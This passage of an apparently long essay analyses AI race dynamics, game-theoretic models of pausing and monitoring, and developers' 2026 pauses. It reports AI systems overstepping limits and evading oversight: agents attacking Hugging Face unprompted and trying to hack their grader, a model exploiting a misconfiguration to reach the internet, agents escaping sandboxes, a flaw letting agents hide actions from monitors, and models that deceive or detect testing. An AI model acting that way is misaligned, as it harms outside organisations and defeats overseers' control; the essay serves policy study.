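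Rivals may instead use the time to catch up. A rival that learns mainly by distilling A's models will slow down when A does, but one with its own ideas and enough compute will not. Catching up can also make a rival less cautious. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard refrains from using a risky technology unless it draws level with the leader. If the leader waits, such a laggard may draw level and start using the technology.

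In the static model by Armstrong and colleagues, a shorter lead leaves A less room for precautions even if A still finishes first. A developer that uses half its lead on testing this year may have to test less when the final system is nearly ready.

### If a less careful developer takes the lead

An essay in Time describes the worry that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may decide everyone's future. In the calculation, this worry corresponds to the difference between B's 20% and A's 5%. Without that difference, losing the lead doesn't reduce safety, and any extra testing lowers the overall risk.

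The difference is hard to measure, and every developer has an interest in believing that it is large. The same calculation can even justify racing. If A speeds up without cutting any safety work and raises its chance of being first to 80%, the overall risk falls from 11% to 8%. If speeding up raises A's own risk to 8%, the overall risk falls only to 10.4%. If B also reacts by cutting corners until its risk is 30%, the overall risk is 12.4%, higher than if A had not sped up. *Against racing to AGI* warns of this danger. The danger is greater if B also considers itself the more careful developer, because then both speed up for the sake of safety. If neither becomes more likely to be first and their risks are 8% and 30%, the overall risk is 16.8%.

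A developer that falls behind may also lose influence over norms and rules. A developer at the frontier can show that a safety method works on the most capable systems, and officials have a reason to ask for its opinion. A commenter on *How to think about slowing AI* objects that this is too simple, because drastic action by a leading developer can create new political possibilities. The commenter cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning whose public warnings led researchers and governments to take the danger more seriously.

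The example of Hinton and Bengio supports the idea that a sacrifice can persuade people, but they had no lead to lose. A company that stops can make this gesture only once, and if nobody follows, it has less influence afterwards. For the restraint in the numerical example to be worthwhile through influence alone, imitation, public pressure or law would have to lower B's risk by almost four points. This is more plausible if the company announces what it wants others to do, and if a government is already considering a rule.

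### Saving the lead for later

A developer can also save its lead and use it to pause when dangerous AI is close. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* calls this a "Surgical Pause". In its example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for just under two years. It would gain almost two years of extra safety research and still finish first. A single leading developer could in theory do the same without anyone's agreement.

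In the table, this is the case in which A's risk falls to 3% and its chance of being first stays at 60%, for an overall risk of 9.8%. That is better than slowing down early, but even a perfectly safe A would leave the 8 percentage points of risk that come from B. To get below 8%, A must make B safer or less likely to be first.

*Pause For Thought* says the main difficulty is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead is. It advises being very conservative about both, which argues against pausing immediately. But rivals can catch up while the leading developer waits for the right moment, and at that moment the commercial reward for finishing will be larger than ever. Rivals also can't tell a developer that is saving its lead for a pause from one that is racing, so they have no reason to slow down. A public commitment would help with this if it specified in advance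 what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Without those terms, the plan depends on the developer's willingness to give up the reward when it is about to finish.

### Safety methods that only careful developers adopt

Some advocates of regulation extend the argument about reckless rivals to safety research. Suppose researchers keep finding new precautions, but no law requires developers to use them. Careful developers adopt the precautions and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them. This small difference in speed grows, because more capable systems attract more investment and help to build their successors. The safety research therefore ends up putting the reckless developers in the lead.

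In the example, a method that removes A's risk entirely still raises the overall risk if it lowers A's chance of being first by more than 15 percentage points and B doesn't change. If the method only halves A's risk, the limit is about 8.6 points. The more careful A already is, the less another precaution can reduce its risk, while the risk if B is first stays just as high.

But the argument holds only if the method is a burden to the developer using it, and many methods aren't. Some make a product more reliable, so customers pay for them, and even a reckless developer has a reason to copy them. Only safety work that slows a developer down without helping it compete can shift the lead. Research can also reduce that slowdown by making an existing precaution easier to carry out. A test that takes a day instead of a month makes A safer or faster, and gives B one less reason to skip it.

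The claim that small differences grow is also uncertain. Anthropic, whose chief executive calls for pacing, is still among the leaders. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because nobody outside the company knows how much its precautions have slowed it, and the advantage of being ahead may increase once AI systems do most of the research. If it does, voluntary precautions that slow a developer down will become riskier. The argument therefore supports work on safety methods that slow developers less, and on rules that make everyone use them. It does little to justify stopping safety research, because a regulator can't require a test that nobody has invented.

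### Two firms that can respond to each other

The sum compares the situation before and after one decision. Real developers can watch each other and change course many times. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, models such a race between two firms:

1. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities.
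2. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. It represents the capability that safety research and institutions can handle at the time.
3. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a catastrophe can strike at any moment. The rate at which this happens, the hazard, may increase as the frontier moves further ahead. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good, whichever firm is in front.
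4. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*. Both firms therefore earn more if they advance together.
5. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*. The higher this rate, the less they care about the future.

In this model, a firm that paces advances at speed *g*, along the safety threshold. A firm that races gains 1 − *g* more units of capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster than under pacing by only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If the rival will race regardless, a firm's own decision to race raises its profit growth by the full (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress is the same either way. These two amounts are the cutoffs between the three regimes in the results.

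| Hazard | Equilibria for firms that start level on the threshold | Range when *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = ½ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing at all times | Above 1 |

When the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, the relevant figure is the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make permanent racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the varying hazard.

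In the lowest regime, the firms don't want to pace together, though the danger to everyone else may still be large. At a hazard of 0.4, permanent racing brings a 33% probability of catastrophe within one unit of time and 86% within five. The firms accept this risk because their profits grow fast enough in the meantime.

The middle regime is a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among AI leaders that it is not in any lab's interest to slow down alone. That is true in the middle regime too, but there each firm would prefer to slow down if the other did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two executives who described their preferences this way in January. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor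 paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. These answers don't commit either firm to anything, so they are only weak evidence of which regime the industry is in.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example from the middle regime, using the values in the table, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. If the firms start tied at the threshold, then in units of a firm's initial profit flow, permanent pacing is worth 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.400 to each firm and permanent racing is worth 1 ÷ (3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448.

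Next, suppose one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 units behind. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival needs 0.2 units of time to catch up. The leader's gain depends on what the rival does after catching up.

| What happens | Value to the leader |
| --- | --- |
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 |
| The leader slows, the rival catches up and keeps racing, and the leader resumes | 0.3396 |
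| The leader slows, the rival catches up, and both pace from then on | 0.370 |

This leader loses about 1.5% if it slows down alone and gains about 7% if the rival joins. It should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to join. A small leader in this example loses little by slowing down first, and the main obstacle is pessimism about whether the rival will follow.

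A developer with a longer lead has more to lose by letting its rival catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm on the threshold that is more than about 0.29 units ahead would rather race forever than let its rival catch up, even if it were certain that both would pace afterwards. A long lead therefore doesn't necessarily make restraint easier. It gives a developer time to slow down safely, but it also brings extra profit that the developer would lose if the two firms paced as equals.

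Firms can also wait too long to pause. In this model, systems above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. With the same constant hazard, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it needed longer, they would lose too much growth by waiting and still be exposed to the danger, so both would keep racing. A developer that saves its lead for a later pause may find that pausing is no longer in its interest.

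Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. At a constant hazard of 0.9, evenly matched firms can't sustain pacing if the rate of safety progress, *g*, is below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.55, both racing and pacing are possible, and above 0.55 permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Racing can persist when safety progress is near its maximum only if the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually with the distance from the threshold. How useful faster safety progress is therefore depends on how suddenly the danger begins.

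These results leave out some of the reasons why A's restraint backfired in the calculation. They assume the two firms are equally dangerous, since the hazard depends only on how far the frontier is above the threshold. If the rival was already racing, the leader's slowing down can only lower the frontier. If the rival were more reckless, losing the lead to it would again add to the risk. The results also cover only two firms, and among dozens, a single firm's refusal to slow down could keep the risk from falling.

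Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety progress doesn't depend on what the firms do. In reality, a developer that slows down can move researchers and compute to safety work, which would raise *g* and strengthen the case for pacing. If safety researchers need the newest models to make progress, slowing down could lower *g* instead. Fudenberg and Koh further assume that firms care only about profit. Executives who fear the wider harm of a catastrophe would be more willing to pace. But profit alone can also lead firms to cooperate in a more dangerous way. When profits grow fast enough relative to the discount rate and the hazard, the firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing.

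### How long a rival can race undetected

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability at once. Real developers use new models internally before releasing them, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed detection lag, *L*. A new capability stays hidden for that time, and it brings its owner no profits and creates no danger until it becomes visible.

Both firms can sustain pacing if each paces as long as it has seen only pacing and threatens to race forever once it sees anything else. A firm that starts racing gains 1 − *g* units of capability on its rival per unit of time until the rival notices, after a lag of *L*. The rival then races too, but it can't move faster than the first firm, which keeps a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) and the extra profit that comes with it. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive.

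With the numbers of the example and a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of cheating is

(1 − *e*<sup>−2.4*L*</sup>) ÷ 2.4 + *e*<sup>−2.4*L*</sup> ÷ 2.9.

The first term covers the time before the rival notices, and the second covers the time after. If the rival notices immediately, the value is 0.3448, the same as racing from the start. If the rival never notices, it is 0.4167, which is more than the 0.400 from pacing. The value equals 0.400 when detection takes about 0.61 units of time, and pacing breaks down if detection takes longer.

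The longest tolerable lag depends strongly on the hazard.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

When the danger is barely large enough for firms to prefer pacing, they have to detect cheating almost immediately to deter it. When the danger is very large, a firm has no incentive to cheat even if nobody would ever find out, because cheating would expose the firm itself to a catastrophe. Firms that underestimate the danger will therefore need much better monitoring than firms that estimate it accurately.

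A lag of 0.61 can't be translated into months. The example is meant to illustrate the mechanism, and it assumes extremely impatient firms, which value profits one unit of time away at only 5% of today's. It also assumes extreme danger, with a 59% probability of catastrophe in each unit of time spent racing. The direction of the effect still carries over. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, could work inside the developers and report progress before release. If rivals learned within days instead of months that a developer had sped up, that developer would gain less from doing so.

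The model also excludes a danger of the lag, because it assumes that hidden capabilities are harmless until release. If a system can cause a catastrophe while its developer is still using it internally, detection at release comes too late, and an early report is more valuable than the model implies. Even perfect monitoring doesn't guarantee pacing, though. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in the middle regime, so firms that expect their rivals to race will race too.

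### Does transparency help?

Armstrong and colleagues found that developers take more risks when they know more about one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests the opposite, mainly because of a difference in timing. In Armstrong's static model, each developer chooses its safety level once, so its rival cannot later reward restraint or punish recklessness. When developers can observe and respond to each other, the same information lets each make its own restraint conditional on the other's.

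The two models give conflicting results when developers are level. In the static model, this is the most dangerous position, because no developer can sustain any safety without a lead. In the model with responses, level developers are the ones that can pace together indefinitely.

Information about a developer can concern its capabilities, such as a published benchmark score, or its actions, such as a report that it has started a larger training run or skipped a test. Emery-Xu's model, in which information can raise or lower the risk, concerns information about capabilities. *Information in risky technology races* concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages, and warns against relying too much on any one model.

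The case for transparency is strong early in a race, when developers have many chances to respond to what they learn about each other. It is weaker near the end, if one last advance could decide the outcome before anyone can react. Even then, outside evaluators could tell rivals whether a developer has kept to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how capable its systems are. Rivals would keep most of the assurance that transparency provides, and a runner-up would have less reason to take risks in a last attempt to win.

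*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can't start again once they stop, and the danger disappears once both have stopped. Each firm would like both to stop but would rather be second, since whoever stops first falls behind until the other notices and follows. If firms are very slow to notice that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium. If they notice quickly, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, and the time they waste waiting for each other shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection lag.

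Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can do harm when each firm suspects that the other may be of a type that never stops. The firms can then end the race in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows, and faster news helps because a willing rival follows sooner. Or both can agree to stop on a set date. Faster news hurts in this case because a firm loses little by racing past the date until it confirms that the other has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

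In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Stopping on an agreed date is possible when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, both firms race forever in every equilibrium. Below 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A monitoring system that cuts the average lag from three units to one would therefore make things worse, but one that cuts it to half a unit would not.

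With the same numbers, this trap exists only in a narrow range, when each firm puts the chance of a willing rival between about 7% and 12%. If both put it at 50% and news takes two units of time to arrive on average, two willing firms have at most a 4.4% chance of racing forever. If both put the chance of a willing rival below about 5%, they race forever however quickly the news arrives.

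## What happened when developers slowed down in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training whenever its safety measures fell behind. By the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all paused or delayed some of their work anyway. These cases show how developers slow down in practice and give some idea of what they gave up by doing so, but they provide much less evidence about how rivals respond.

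### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was built on if-then commitments, which required the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the resulting pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to comply. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the pledge covered deployment as well as development.

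Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, has no such pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of precautions it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and publicly grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are with their current safeguards, including any gap between those safeguards and what it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

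In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its capability thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade many of them. It also doubted that a company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called protecting a model against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

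The company's strategic argument matters most here. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes it: if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". By the calculation in the previous section, this is right only if the rivals are considerably more dangerous than Anthropic and don't become more careful in response to the pause. Anthropic's history suggests that rivals do respond to some things, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. But a developer gives up much less by adopting a policy than by pausing.

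Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, and Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly and before it reached the levels where it expected to fail, and it had always called the policy a living document. But a pledge that Anthropic can rewrite when it becomes burdensome is not the kind of convincing commitment that might slow its rivals. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

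Anthropic dropped the pledge but still held back a model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If he is right, this restraint probably set its developer back more than any other that year, though the estimate is his own and he published it months later. He was answering a critic, Nathan Calvin, who had listed signs that Anthropic was racing like everyone else, including deals for $500 billion worth of compute and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions Amodei cites involved substantial sacrifices, but suspects that other considerations forced several of them.

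### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Nobody had told them to attack it. They also tried to break into the system that graded their performance.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. RL trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, while smaller training runs, other research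 and work on products continued. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until August 28, according to the company's later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI started to release Astra six days after that run began.

OpenAI says the new safeguards came at "great cost". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but it excludes the engineers' time and whatever OpenAI lost by delaying training.

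The second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI suspended both training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on.

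The 11 days produced real repairs, but it is harder to say whether they were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several further weaknesses earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

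OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, 22 days after it happened. A rival that had slowed down because OpenAI had, and that relied on its announcements, would have stayed slow for those 22 days, twice the length of the pause. This kind of detection lag makes joint pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

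In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier RL training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's August pause, these measures stopped only the kind of work that seemed most likely to go wrong.

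Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay in mid-September while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Even if every company holds back a model when it finds a problem, each still decides for itself what counts as a problem, with its rivals' release dates in mind.

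### The call to pace the frontier

By September, some developers were discussing slowing down without waiting for another accident. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the company might slow down if rivals did too. Resignations and warnings from former researchers had added to the pressure, and employees had supported a slowdown in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12.

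Amodei had changed his mind for two reasons. The first was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), which had sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

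He thinks that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those failures directly. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could, he believes, greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't propose to stop training, and his plan has three steps:

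1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
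3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised on the same day that OpenAI would match it. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also expressed support, but neither the endorsements nor Altman's promise set a limit on any company's pace. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse of a new model but do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. President Trump rejected a slowdown altogether.

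Other companies were therefore willing to match the step that required the least sacrifice from them. That step could still make the second one easier by providing some of the verification needed for an agreed pace.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only the company's staff are using might also sabotage its successor. Much depends on company practices that a tester can't judge from the model alone, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it. Some models can also detect testing. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it wants to do this work and has since signed a contract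 with OpenAI, but the argument about timing is hard to dispute.

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. The other evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. He thinks METR's six-person team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

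Six people can still learn things that outsiders cannot. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

Companies scaled back even the least demanding of the three steps, giving outside evaluators access, when they had to carry it out. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the government, and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that none of the labs has delivered fully employee-like access, because they have trade secrets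 to protect and such access is expensive and annoying.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down, though no accident had prompted it. The company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would extend the delay if its safety and security work wasn't far enough along by then. It had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and stopped the general release of new ones until it could detect misuse better. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100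 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Some indirect evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" on October 26 in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR's team could presumably confirm the dates if its access is as broad as Anthropic says.

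Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude models would reach the level of capability he fears, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

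The real delay would be shorter still, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets the company back by only seven days, or six weeks over six generations. By the same calculation, a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back by six to nine months. The wait causes a longer delay when each new model speeds up research by a larger factor, which is also when self-improvement is most dangerous.

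Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful companies can build AI safely. He relies partly on what he calls a race to the top, in which rivals copy good practices because customers, journalists and above all job candidates reward them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This competition could lead companies to use evaluators or publish risk reports, but it is less likely to make them accept delays unless researchers would rather work for a company that falls behind.

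### Whether rivals slowed down

Release dates are the easiest evidence to compare.

| Restraint | Period | A rival's release in that period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, September 22 |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | November to January | Google's Gemini 4 Neon, November 18 |

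Each time a company held back, both it and its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, in the month when it should have started pretraining their successor.

Mythos is the best candidate for a case in which restraint let a rival catch up. In April, AISI noted a jump in hacking ability in both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, while Anthropic was still holding Mythos back. That fits Amodei's claim that the company gave up much of its lead. But OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.5 well before then, and it might have released the model on the same day even if Anthropic had released Mythos in February.

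Google may have gained from Anthropic's later delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. However, Google released the first of the four before Anthropic's prospectus made the delay public, so Google is unlikely to have sped up the series in response.

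The dates also don't show that rivals ignored the pauses. Companies take months to build a model, so Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 5.5 before OpenAI stopped training on September 20. If a rival trained more slowly because of OpenAI's pause, the effect would show up in releases months later. That effect would be hard to detect, because the leading American companies are often a few months apart. Amodei calls Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" by that standard, while OpenAI's two pauses together lasted less than four weeks.

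The companies' statements show that they would like their rivals to join them, but no rival announced a pause to match OpenAI's in September or Anthropic's in November. A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence's abilities should exceed people's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI doesn't know what standards its rivals apply. A company in that position can't tell whether its rivals have matched its restraint.

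A few overlapping pauses, most prompted by incidents, cannot show what caused rivals' choices. When Anthropic stopped some of its training in August, it may have been following OpenAI's example, reacting to the attack on Hugging Face, or dealing with the break-ins by its own models. Meta may have delayed Muse for reasons unrelated to either company. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know what each company had planned before its rival paused and when it changed those plans. Embedded evaluators could collect that information if the companies let them see the training schedules.

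## Regulation that binds every developer in one country

In 2026, no developer announced a pause to match a rival's, but a law can make rivals slow down at the same time. Suppose every developer in a country must test each new model for two months before releasing it. The tests still cost money, but a developer that does them no longer falls behind its domestic rivals, because they are testing too. This works only if a developer loses more than it gains by breaking the rule.

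### When a penalty deters

A developer that cares only about profit will obey a rule if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer earns an extra $400 million by skipping the tests while its rival does them. If the fine is $1 billion and the regulator catches 30% of offenders, the expected penalty is $300 million, so skipping is profitable. It becomes unprofitable if the regulator catches more than 40% or the fine exceeds about $1.33 billion. AI tools that help a regulator find breaches can therefore deter developers in the same way as a larger fine.

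The gain from skipping tests also depends on what the rival does. If the rival skips its tests, a developer that does them may lose customers worth $600 million, so the expected penalty has to exceed that amount. A fine of $1 billion with a detection rate of 50% gives an expected penalty of only $500 million. Under that rule, a developer obeys if it expects its rival to obey and cheats if it expects its rival to cheat, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A regulator should therefore be strictest at the start, when developers don't yet believe that their rivals comply.

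No developer can pay more than it owns, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to collect the fine. The law therefore has to punish developers for skipping a required test, whether or not any harm follows.

### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a race needs rules. Fernández Domingos and Han later based the game they gave to people on this model. An unsafe developer again moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, and an unsafe winner may again lose everything, with probability *p* if it ignored safety throughout. Here, though, two developers race to finish a fixed number of steps. The first to finish wins 10,000 points, and they split the prize if they tie. In each round they also share 4 points of income in proportion to their speed, and a developer that works safely loses 1 point. A regulator may catch an unsafe developer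 in any round, and the developer then earns no income for that round.

Each of the 100 developers follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditional (starting safe, then copying the rival's last move). Developers change strategies mostly by copying each other, not by calculating their best move. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other earns, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate how common each strategy is in the long run.

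In a short race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 points per step, so the income hardly matters. The table shows a developer's average winnings per round, in units of 100 points, when *p* is 60%.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Developer is safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is *p* instead, the bottom row becomes 1.5 × (1 − *p*) and 0.75 × (1 − *p*). Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 33%. But safe behaviour spreads through the population only if it earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires *p* to be above 78%. For an unsafe speed of *s*, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

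Han and colleagues call the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone, where developers would all earn more if they were all safe but end up unsafe. A rule raises their earnings only in this zone. Above 78% they are safe without a rule, and below 33% a rule stops them from taking risks that pay off on average. Conditional players make no difference, because a developer that is safe even once loses the race. More competitors widen the zone, since a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

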